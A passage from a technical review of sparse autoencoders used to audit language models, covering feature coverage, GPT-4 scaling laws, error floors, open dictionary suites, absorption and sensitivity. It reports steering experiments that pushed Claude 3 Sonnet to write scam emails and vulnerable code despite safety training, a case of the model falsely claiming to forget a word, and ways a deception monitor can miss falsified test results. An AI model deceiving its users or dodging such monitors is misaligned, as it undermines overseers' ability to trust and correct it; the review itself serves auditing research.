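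This test produced the earlier figure of about 60% for London boroughs, although the model could name dozens of streets in many of them. The percentage depends on the test, which would count a borough feature as missing if it ranked sixth or had a vague description. Even so, the model could say much more about London than an auditor could find by searching the dictionary.

To measure how coverage depends on frequency, the researchers examined between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose names that were single words with few other meanings, and counted them in text similar to the autoencoder's training data. In all four categories, common concepts usually had features and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance was slightly lower than

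p = 1 / N

where N is the number of *live* features. When the team divided out the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

With 12 million live features, a concept has an even chance of having its own feature if it occurs slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need 1 billion live features just to have about an even chance, which is about 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the features were still dead, the dictionary would need about 2.9 billion in total.

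The compute needed for training would rise faster than the number of features. The team reasons that if an autoencoder needs to encounter a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Since compute depends on features multiplied by training steps, a dictionary 83 times as large would take roughly 83 × 83, or 6,900, times as much. This rough figure assumes no improvement in the method, but it explains why simply training larger dictionaries is an unattractive way to cover rare concepts.

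*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* overstates the study's result by citing it as a finding that dictionaries need billions of features to capture rare concepts reliably. The study extrapolated that figure from dictionaries with at most 12 million live features, and the number required depends on how rare the concept is. The study also tested only concepts with simple names. It is far from clear how to count occurrences of a concept such as "pretending to be cooperative", or whether the same rule would apply to it.

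Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether the autoencoder's training data or Claude 3 Sonnet's affects which concepts get features, because the two datasets were very similar. If a concept is missing because it was rare in the autoencoder's data, adding text on the topic might produce a feature for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe specialised autoencoders that change how the training data is sampled. They warn that improvements due to the data may be wrongly attributed to the autoencoder's design. An auditor can also only choose extra text for concerns that someone has already thought of.

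As the team cautions, several related features may still encode a concept that has no feature of its own, like New York City in the earlier example. An auditor with labelled examples could train a classifier to combine those features.

The team thinks it probably missed most of the features, even in the middle layer, and that the full number is orders of magnitude larger. It also thinks that finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training the subject model. Bricken and colleagues had raised a similar possibility after the one-layer study. Anthropic says finding a full set with 2024 techniques would be prohibitively expensive. The researchers hoped for autoencoders that needed less compute, or that could learn rare features from less data.

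### Safety-related features

The dictionary had millions of features, so the team had to search for the ones relevant to safety. They mostly used prompts about a specific concern, and sometimes looked at the neighbours of a feature they had already found. For unsafe code, they trained a linear classifier on feature strengths, using a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. In each case they were searching for known concepts, although training the dictionary had required no labels.

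Templeton and colleagues list about 90 features on topics including backdoors in code, biological weapons, deception, seizing power and AI systems escaping human control. Several changed the model's behaviour when the team steered with them. Set to five times its maximum activation, the unsafe-code feature led the model to write a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. A secrecy feature led it to plan a lie in its written reasoning. A feature for scam emails, set to ten times its maximum, led the model to write a scam email despite its safety training.

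The labels can make the list sound more alarming than it is. One feature is labeled "treacherous turns", a term for an AI system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The passages that activated it most strongly include complaints about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. The training data includes text about betrayal, so it would be surprising if the model had no such feature. Anthropic's team stresses that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different things. It also says that the presence of a feature for sycophantic praise shows only that the model could be sycophantic.

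A feature's activity at a revealing moment is more informative. In one experiment, the team asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this while the word is still in its input, but the model claimed that it had. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When they set this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. Steering with a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

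This experiment comes closest to an audit, and the researchers say they might not have predicted that internal conflict would be involved. But they knew from the start that the answer was false, as would anyone who read the transcript and understood transformers. Using the feature as a lie detector would require knowing how often it is active when the model is honest and how often it is inactive when the model lies, and a single type of prompt cannot provide those rates.

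The team compared features with simple directions in seven cases. They found each simple direction by subtracting activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. In every case, steering with the feature had worked, and one or two positive and negative examples had been enough to find the feature. The team adjusted the strength of the simple direction by hand to make the comparison fair.

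In two cases, gender bias and agreement, the simple direction worked about as well as the feature. In the other five, only the feature steered the model usefully:

- secrecy
- sycophancy
- code errors
- self-improving AI
- making methamphetamine

This is an advantage when examples are scarce, but the comparison favours features because the team selected only cases where features had already succeeded. It also tests steering, whereas an auditor may care more about detection. The team says other methods may be as good or better with more examples, which later researchers tested with much larger sets of probes.

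Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that any of the features are useful for safety, only that many seem plausibly useful. They expect the main benefit to be finding abstractions that nobody thought to specify in advance. To test that, investigators would need to search a model for a problem that someone else knew about but they did not. Nobody had set up such a test with Claude 3 Sonnet.

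## GPT-4 and the scaling law for reconstruction error

Templeton and colleagues reported only that their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations. A month later, in June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a formula for how the reconstruction error on GPT-4's activations falls as the dictionary grows. The formula includes a term that does not depend on dictionary size, which implies that some error would remain no matter how many features the dictionary had.

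### Training 16 million features

The team trained its largest dictionary, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens. The activations came from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where the researchers expected to find many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They also trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and ran many of their side experiments only on that model.

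TopK keeps only the *k* strongest features on each token and doesn't penalize their strengths, so it should avoid shrinkage. To check this, the team kept the same features active and recalculated the strengths that would best reconstruct the activation. For ordinary dictionaries, the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, but for TopK dictionaries they were not. This correction closed only part of the gap in error between the two methods, so TopK must have another advantage.

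TopK gives every token exactly *k* features, however simple or complicated the text, which the team thinks is probably not optimal. The two most frequently active features in GPT-2 small tracked how far into a passage a token was. They were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, and the team suspected that TopK was cutting off their weaker activations. An auditor who monitors a TopK feature should likewise expect to miss its activation on any token where *k* other features are stronger.

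Two measures to reduce dead features made the large dictionary practical. First, each feature's encoder weights start out parallel to its decoder direction, so the feature initially responds to the same direction it writes. Second, an extra loss term trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. For each activation, this term uses the few hundred dead features that respond most strongly. It adds about 10% to the compute needed for training.

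With both measures, 7% of the 16 million features were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones. Anthropic's dictionary was twice as large but had only 12 million live features. By the coverage rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the difference would be a modest gain in coverage, though the rule may not hold for GPT-4.

### The formula and its constants

Gao and colleagues fitted the following law to dictionaries with different numbers of features n and different values of k:

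L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

L is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstruction is perfect and 1 if it is no better than predicting the average.

| Constant | Fitted value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| α | −0.50 | Sets the level of the error that more features can remove |
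| βₖ | 0.26 | Changes that level with k |
| βₙ | −0.017 | Makes the error fall as n grows |
| γ | −0.042 | Makes it fall faster when k is larger |
| ζ | −1.32 | Sets the level of the floor |
| η | −0.085 | Lowers the floor as k grows |

For any fixed k, the first term is a power law in n and the second is a constant. At k = 32, ln k is 3.466. The exponent on n is then −0.017 − 0.042 × 3.466 = −0.1626, and the number in front is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466) = 1.493. The floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466) = 0.199. The law becomes:

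L(n, 32) = 1.493 n^(−0.1626) + 0.199

A dictionary of 131,072 features has a predicted error of 0.220 + 0.199, or about 0.42. With 128 times as many features (16,777,216), the predicted error is 0.100 + 0.199, or about 0.30. The 0.199 is a floor that adding features doesn't reduce, and it makes up two-thirds of the error at the larger size. Halving the rest takes about 71 times as many features, so reducing the total error to 0.25 would take roughly a billion features.

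The same calculation for larger values of k gives:

| k | Error at 131,072 features | Error at 16.8 million features | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Raising k reduces the error much more efficiently than adding features. According to the law, an autoencoder with 131,072 features and 512 active per token reconstructs GPT-4's activations better than one with 16.8 million features and 32 active. But someone would then have to read 512 features for each token, and the features might be worse. In GPT-2 small, explanations based on token patterns became less accurate as k rose. At k = 512, close to that model's 768 dimensions, many features were active on a large share of tokens and were noticeably harder to interpret.

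### How far to trust the fit

The figure of 0.30 is an extrapolation from a fit to dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 features, each trained until its error stopped improving. OpenAI did not have the compute to train the 16-million-feature dictionary that far, so they left it out of the fit. The law also applies only when k is small compared with the dimension of the activations, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that dimension.

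Compute is a serious obstacle to testing the law on larger dictionaries. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training a dictionary of n features grew roughly as n^0.65. A dictionary with 128 times as many features would therefore need about 23 times as many tokens and, since compute depends on features multiplied by tokens, about 3,000 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues assumed faster growth, with data increasing in proportion to features. Gao and colleagues point out that the slower trend must eventually break down, because each feature would otherwise receive almost no training signal.

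The height of the floor is also less certain than the constants suggest. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate law for the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute C, measured as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute:

L = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

With unlimited compute, the predicted reconstruction error approaches 0.09. The joint law's floor is still about 0.16 at k = 512, the largest k in the study. Both fits support a floor, but at different values, and outsiders cannot refit either one without GPT-4's activations.

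Every measurement used passages of only 64 tokens, which the team says may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. In GPT-2 small, later tokens were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features by then. Audit transcripts can run to thousands of tokens, so an auditor may well face a larger error than the law predicts.

### Larger subject models

OpenAI also trained dictionaries on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The series ran from a model with about a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to GPT-4 itself. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed more features to reach the same error. The exponent was also worse, so each additional feature reduced the error by less.

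The paper plots these results but does not list the exponents. For a rough comparison, the team gives an exponent of about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, which is outside the series. At that rate, halving the removable error would take 14 times as many features, compared with 71 times for GPT-4 at k = 32. The two exponents may have been fitted differently, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

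This is the most direct evidence about whether results from small transformers carry over to large ones, because the method and model family stayed the same while compute varied by six orders of magnitude. It suggests that a dictionary large enough for a small model will leave more unexplained in a large one. Some of the effect may come from keeping k at 32. If a larger model represents more concepts at once, 32 features will cover a smaller share of them, and an auditor could compensate by reading more features per token. The series ends with GPT-4, so applying the trend to later frontier models is extrapolation.

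### Why 98.2% and 10% describe the same reconstruction

The 16-million-feature dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with it GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Both figures come from the same increase in prediction loss.

Loss recovered compares that rise with the much larger rise caused by setting the activation to zero. The compute figure instead measures how much less training compute would give a model the same loss. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute. In the earlier example, a reconstruction that raised the loss from 2 to 2.16 recovered 98%. If cutting compute tenfold happened to raise that model's loss by the same amount, the reconstruction would be equivalent to removing 90% of its training compute.

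The compute figure matters to an auditor because much of what separates a frontier model from its predecessors comes from the last tenfold increase in compute, often including the abilities that a safety assessment examines. But the figure doesn't mean that GPT-4 with the reconstruction behaves like a particular smaller model, or that the missing 90% consists of advanced abilities. Both numbers are averages over ordinary text, so neither would change noticeably if the reconstruction destroyed a behaviour that appears once in a million passages.

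Neither figure measures whether people can understand the features. Gao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small by replacing each feature's actual strength with the strength predicted by an automatically generated explanation, which was a short token pattern with wildcards. In the best case, the model then predicted text somewhat better than a bigram model, which guesses the next token from the current one alone. The explanations missed most of what the dictionary reconstructed. Richer explanations in English would presumably do better, but the team found them too expensive to evaluate this way.

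They had no such measurement for GPT-4, but their impression was discouraging. Most features in GPT-2 small seemed interpretable even on randomly chosen activations, but they write that a large fraction of random activations in GPT-4 were "not yet adequately monosemantic". They did find more sophisticated features in GPT-4, including ones that responded to the same concept in several languages and to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. A feature's strongest activations can thus look impressive while its typical activations remain unclear, which would mislead an auditor who reads only the top examples. The researchers think better techniques, more features and more training tokens might solve the problem.

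Some evidence suggests that more training helps. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" used 61 classification tasks, such as recognising a language or a person's occupation, and looked for the single feature that best solved each one. In GPT-4's largest dictionary, features suited to these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, although the training never used the task labels. A large dictionary whose training stopped early may therefore lack features it would otherwise have learned.

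### What the floor may consist of

Gao and colleagues did not at first expect a floor, because an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct any activation, but they included one because it substantially improved the fit. They hypothesize that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured resemble random noise. When they trained dictionaries on pure noise with 768 dimensions, the error fell with an exponent of only −0.04. Halving the error would take 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as many features. Over any practical range of sizes, such a slow decline would look like a floor.

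In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error, or "dark matter", that a dictionary leaves unexplained. They used existing dictionaries for three open models: Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For each dictionary, they fitted a linear formula to predict the error from the original activation, using 150,000 activations to fit it and another 97,000 to test it.

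A linear formula is worth trying because some missing features would cause errors that it can predict from the activation. Suppose a dictionary has no feature for a concept whose direction is (0, 0, 1), and none of its other features has a component in that direction. The reconstruction will always miss the third number of the activation, and a linear formula can predict this error perfectly by copying that number. If the error instead depends on complicated interactions between concepts, a linear formula will fail to predict it.

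The formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and in most cases 70% to 95% of the variance in its size. As dictionaries grew, the linearly predictable part of the error shrank. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call *nonlinear error*, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active features was held fixed. It is a natural candidate for the floor, although it seemed to decline a little in some other layers.

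They then tested whether the two parts differ in kind:

- A new sparse autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error.
- The features learned from the nonlinear error scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability.
- Adding either part back to the reconstruction repaired the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

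The first two differences are small, so they are only weak evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. The last result has a clearer implication for audits. The subject model predicts text worse without the nonlinear error, so an auditor can't dismiss that error as meaningless noise.

A poor choice of active features does not seem to be the main cause either. When the researchers kept the dictionary but used a slower search to choose the best features for each activation, total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5% and the nonlinear error hardly changed. Dictionaries trained on the preceding layer's output and on the attention and MLP outputs predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error, which suggests that a small part of that error reflects how the model combines information from different places. Templeton and colleagues' idea that concepts are spread over several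 layers does not explain the floor by itself. As Shi and colleagues point out, a dictionary can still reconstruct one layer's activations when a concept extends beyond that layer.

Large dictionaries mostly had high errors on the same tokens as small ones, so an auditor could use a small dictionary to find the passages where a large one is likely to be unreliable.

A later experiment supports the distinction between the two parts of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes dictionaries for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 that were trained only on clinical text. They left a smaller error on that text than general-purpose dictionaries did, and less of that error was linearly predictable. This is expected if the linearly predictable part consists largely of features that a general-purpose dictionary had no room for. Specialisation thus removes errors that a larger dictionary might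 also have removed, but the remaining error is harder to capture.

### Concepts that take up many features

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers a different reason why adding features might bring little benefit. Some concepts may need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle in a two-dimensional plane. A dictionary can describe the circle with a few features or cover it with dozens, each active on a short arc. In a toy experiment, adding features to a circle kept reducing the training loss slightly long after the first few. Training might therefore use features to refine common concepts like this and never reach the rare ones.

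Their model treats the dictionary as a budget of N features to divide among concepts. The concept ranked i by frequency occurs with probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If it receives nᵢ features, the loss when it occurs is proportional to nᵢ^(−β). (These α and β are unrelated to those in OpenAI's law.) Training should then choose the division that minimises the total:

Σᵢ pᵢ nᵢ^(−β), subject to Σᵢ nᵢ = N

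If every concept were a single direction, one feature each would be enough, and the dictionary would add concepts in order of frequency. This fits the pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. With multi-dimensional concepts, the outcome depends on which exponent is larger. When β is greater than α, extra features for the same concept soon stop helping, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller than α, the number of concepts found grows only as

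N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, this exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many concepts. The total loss would fall as N^(−0.05), slowly enough to appear to have leveled off. Even one multi-dimensional concept can severely limit how many concepts a dictionary finds. In a simulation where only the most common concept was multi-dimensional, a dictionary with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts.

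An auditor who judged coverage by the dictionary's size, or even by its count of live features, would then greatly overestimate it. Whether real dictionaries behave this way depends on the exponents α and β, which nobody knows. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how often features activate in two Gemma 2 dictionaries, assuming each feature corresponds to one concept. They measured a β of about 0.05 on artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, and a β that low would put dictionaries in the wasteful regime.

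Those spheres were hollow, however, so the concept always had the same strength. When the researchers let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, extra features stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also checked Gemma 2 dictionaries for features with nearly identical directions, which would be a sign that many features were being wasted on one concept. In some of the dictionaries, only between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour that close. In the dictionary they inspected further, with about 262,000 features, those neighbours were all dead. The researchers leave the question open, but on this evidence multi-dimensional concepts are probably not using up most of the features in dictionaries of that size. Nobody has published the same check for the 16 million features of GPT-4.

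### Errors hidden by a dominant direction

Comparing floors between models is difficult because a single direction can dominate the percentage of variance explained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, which the dictionaries reconstructed almost perfectly. The paper calls the variance in all other directions content variance, and the dictionaries left 33% of it unexplained.

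If a share w of the variance lies along the dominant direction and the dictionary reconstructs that direction exactly, then the unexplained share of the rest is larger than the reported share by a factor of

1 / (1 − w)

For the Qwen dictionaries this factor was about 890, so w was about 99.9%. Across the models in the study, standard dictionaries with 64 active features left 12% to 33% of the content variance unexplained. Bypass, the paper's proposed remedy, removed about a third of this error for Qwen but less than 5% for each of the other models, so most of the missing content has some other cause.

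Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before training, which reduces one source of this distortion. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation on the first token of a passage is more than ten times as long as those on later tokens, and without scaling it would dominate the average. A normalised error of 0.30 on GPT-4 therefore does not show that its dictionary is worse than one that explains 99.96% of Qwen's variance. To compare them, an auditor would need the error outside the dominant direction for both models, at the same number of active features.

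## Open dictionaries for models of many sizes

OpenAI found that larger subject models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error, but outsiders can't check this without GPT-4's activations. With an open model, anyone with the hardware can run the model, insert a public dictionary and measure how much worse the model predicts. Several developers have released dictionaries for open models of very different sizes. Researchers have used them to find faults that the standard measurements miss, but have learned much less about the effect of subject-model size.

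### The public suites

Google DeepMind released its first suite of open dictionaries, for the Gemma 2 models, in July 2024. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. The dictionaries cover every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Their activation rule, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and leaves its strength unchanged above that threshold. Unlike TopK, it lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

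The suite took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations (over 20 million gigabytes). A single dictionary takes far less compute to train. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,000-feature dictionary in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training on 8 billion activations takes about a day, not counting the time needed to produce them by running Gemma.

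He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in *Llama Scope*. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, which covers seven of its own models, in May 2026. In the table, K, M and B stand for thousands, millions and billions.

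| Suite | Subject models (parameters) | Features per dictionary | L0 | Reconstruction measures | Interpretability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2B, 9B, 27B | 16K to 1M (131K for 27B) | Several settings per size | Loss increase, unexplained variance | Human and automated, 9B only |
| Llama Scope | 8B | 32K, 128K | A chosen average | Loss increase, explained variance | Human and automated |
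| Gemma Scope 2 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 16K to 1M | Targets from 10 to 150 | Loss increase, unexplained variance | Automated, 1B only |
| Qwen-Scope | 1.7B to 35B | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | None in its account of training | None in its account of training |

The Gemma papers plot reconstruction as curves over many values of L0, so no single number represents a suite. The table therefore lists measures instead of scores.

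Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released dictionaries for two larger open models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and DeepSeek R1 (671 billion). Both models are closer in size to those that developers assess before release. AuditBench, a later comparison of auditing tools, used the Llama dictionary. But these two models differ from Google's and Alibaba's in much more than size, so adding them to the table would still not isolate the effect of size.

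### Why the suites do not yet show an effect of model size

Gemma Scope 2 has the best design for such an experiment. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) list the same dictionary sizes and L0 targets for all five models in the technical paper, at layers chosen at the same relative depths. A researcher could therefore keep these settings fixed and change only the subject model. The paper does not report that comparison in numbers. Its interpretability scores cover only the 1-billion-parameter model and, according to the caption, so does its main plot of reconstruction against L0.

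For most Qwen models, the number of features is 16 times the dimension of the activations. The dictionaries for the 1.7-billion-parameter model have 32,000 features and those for the 27-billion-parameter model have 80,000, so a difference in error could come from either the subject model or the dictionary. Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-30B-A3B would be a cleaner test, because both have 2,048-dimensional activations and dictionaries with 32,000 features and an L0 of 50. However, the larger model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, so the two models differ in more than size. The wider dictionaries for the larger model don't isolate the effect of dictionary size, because their L0 is 100 instead of 50.

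Lieberum and colleagues report one comparison across model sizes. They estimated how evenly the effect on the model's next-token prediction is spread across the active features. If two of 100 active features had equal effects and the rest had none, the score would be 0.02; if all 100 had equal effects, it would be 1. The effect became more diffuse as L0 rose, and this pattern seemed not to depend on model size. This is mildly encouraging for attribution on larger models, although the comparison covers only the Gemma 2 family and doesn't measure whether the features are correct.

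Comparing suites with each other is harder because they define reconstruction differently. Lieberum and colleagues use the same measure as OpenAI's scaling law, while He and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation itself. Averaged over many activations, the unexplained shares are roughly:

Gemma Scope: E / V

Llama Scope: E / (V + M)

Here E is the average squared error, V is the variance around the average activation, and M is the squared length of that average. The second formula never gives a higher figure than the first for the same reconstruction. If E is 0.3, V is 1 and M is 3, the first gives 30% unexplained and the second gives 7.5%.

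A dictionary's quality also depends on the data. *Qwen-Scope* filters activations with extremely large norms out of training. Most of these come from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially from the first token of a passage. Lieberum and colleagues found that error in the residual stream rose rapidly over the first few tokens of a passage and then more gradually, which supports the earlier concern about OpenAI's 64-token passages. Their dictionaries did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection, which they suspect is because the training text was mainly English. An average across datasets could hide a serious weakness when auditing a model's behaviour in other languages.

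Interpretability scores for Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 are also hard to compare because they come from different tests. For Gemma Scope, a language model predicted the strength of each activation, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. For Gemma Scope 2, a model only had to sort passages by whether they activated the feature.

### From base models to assistants

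Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries without any user-assistant conversations. The first Gemma Scope includes a direct test of whether this matters. Lieberum and colleagues applied dictionaries from the base version of Gemma 2 9B to responses written by its instruction-tuned version, and compared them with dictionaries trained on the tuned model's activations. The base dictionaries raised prediction loss only slightly more than the tuned model's dictionaries did, but they were further behind in the variance they explained.

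The team suggests that instruction tuning mostly changes the weight of existing features, but also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a small increase in loss would give little reassurance to an auditor, who may be looking for those added features. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by continuing to train the base dictionaries on the tuned models' responses to user prompts.

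McDougall and colleagues also released tools for studying concepts spread over several layers. Templeton and colleagues had considered this spreading a fundamental obstacle. One of the tools, the cross-layer transcoder, predicts the outputs of all the MLP layers together from their inputs. The compute for a straightforward implementation grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues provide cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. For the larger models, they released dictionaries that cover four layers jointly.

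Some of the released dictionaries come in several copies trained from different random seeds, so outsiders can check whether a feature recurs. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that recurrence alone does not validate a feature's meaning.

### SAEBench and practical tasks

Reconstruction and sparsity matter to an auditor only if they predict something useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built SAEBench, a set of tests that any dictionary can take, to find out. As Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe it, the benchmark combines the standard measurements with tests on downstream tasks. Researchers had proposed several such tasks:

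- Sparse probing: can a few features classify a known concept?
- Removing a spurious correlation: if a classifier relies on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession, does deleting features for the cue fix it?
- Disentangling: can someone change one fact about a thing, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing the others?
- Unlearning: does suppressing features remove knowledge of one topic and leave the rest intact?

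For interpretability, the benchmark uses the same kind of sorting test as Gemma Scope 2 and scores the share of correct answers.

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on the practical tasks. Their clearest example is the Matryoshka dictionary, in which the first part must reconstruct the activation without the rest. Matryoshka dictionaries did slightly worse than others on the standard measurements but substantially better at separating concepts. An auditor who needed to separate concepts would have chosen the wrong dictionary by picking the one with the lowest error.

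An artificial experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues review suggests one reason. The experimenters generated data from 128 known features and checked how many a TopK dictionary recovered. It recovered 98.4% when k, the number of features active at once, was 20, but only 23.4% when k was 50, even though a larger k normally reduces the error. Real activations may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to raise k just to get closer to the floor in OpenAI's law.

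### Absorption and silent features

SAEBench also tests for feature absorption. For example, a feature that appears to mark words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption in *A is for Absorption* using features that mark a word's first letter, which is easy to check.

A two-dimensional example shows why training encourages this. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "begins with S" and (0, 1) the direction for the word "short". The activation is (1, 0) on other S words and (1, 1) on "short". Two solutions reconstruct both activations perfectly:

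| | Direction of the S feature | Direction of the "short" feature | Active on "short" | Sparsity penalty on "short" (before λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Both | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| With absorption | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Only "short" | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Training leads to the second solution because it has a lower penalty and the same error. The S feature only has to switch off on "short", and the encoder weights (1, −1) do this by giving 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". TopK has no such penalty, but absorption still frees one of its *k* places.

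In this example, the subject model's activation still contains the information that "short" begins with S, and a probe could read it. The passages that activate the S feature would also look correct, since every one of them begins with S.

An auditor might find a convincing feature for deception and monitor it across thousands of transcripts. If the dictionary also has a narrower feature for, say, falsified test results, the deception feature may be inactive on every transcript where the model falsifies results. The auditor can also monitor features whose directions overlap with the deception direction, as (1, 1) overlaps with (1, 0), but in a dictionary with a million features, many directions will overlap slightly for other reasons. A probe trained on examples of deception avoids this problem if the examples include falsified results.

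*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that Google used a version of Matryoshka training partly because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption. That makes sense in the example above, because an S feature in the first part of the dictionary would have to work on "short" without the more specific feature.

### Sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow

First letters are easy to check, but most features have no correct labels to test against. Tian and colleagues estimated sensitivity without such labels or even a description of the feature. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 10 new passages with the same property. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activate the feature.

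Their most detailed results come from a Gemma Scope dictionary with 1 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. Most interpretable features did well, but an auditor could not have identified the ones that did badly from their labels and scores.

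A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor passages. To check, the researchers mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature with genuine activating passages and unrelated ones, and asked people to rate them blind. The raters called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, and called only one failed passage unrelated. This is good evidence that the low scores were usually due to the features rather than the passages.

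Tian and colleagues then compared 29 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with 1 million, so a dictionary 16 times as large missed about twice as many passages. Dictionaries with a higher L0 were somewhat more sensitive at any given size. Both trends remained when the researchers controlled for how often features were active. Larger dictionaries were also less sensitive for all seven kinds they took from SAEBench, including Matryoshka, on both Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

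A larger dictionary, the obvious remedy for the coverage problem in Claude 3 Sonnet, may add the rare concept an auditor wants but make the average feature less dependable. Standard measurements would not show this decline. McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstructed better without any significant change in interpretability scores, and Tian and colleagues note that SAEBench found improvements in both reconstruction and interpretability. Google's model card for one set of dictionaries, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and an L0 between 30 and 60, although versions with 1 million features are available.

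An average sensitivity of 0.86 may be inadequate for monitoring because absorption produces systematic misses. If misses were independent, the chance of missing three relevant passages in a row would be 0.14³, or about 0.3%. But a feature that does not activate on "short" will miss the word every time it appears, so checking more transcripts does not help.

The scores may also make the features look better than they are, for two reasons. First, Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and remained active when the passages were shortened. These filters excluded about half the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the largest ones, including the rare features an auditor may need most. Second, the new passages are written to resemble the feature's own examples. A feature that responded only to bluffing in poker could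 therefore score 1.0, and an auditor who labelled it "deception" would be misled, because it would miss every other kind of deception.

### Do interpretability scores predict steering?

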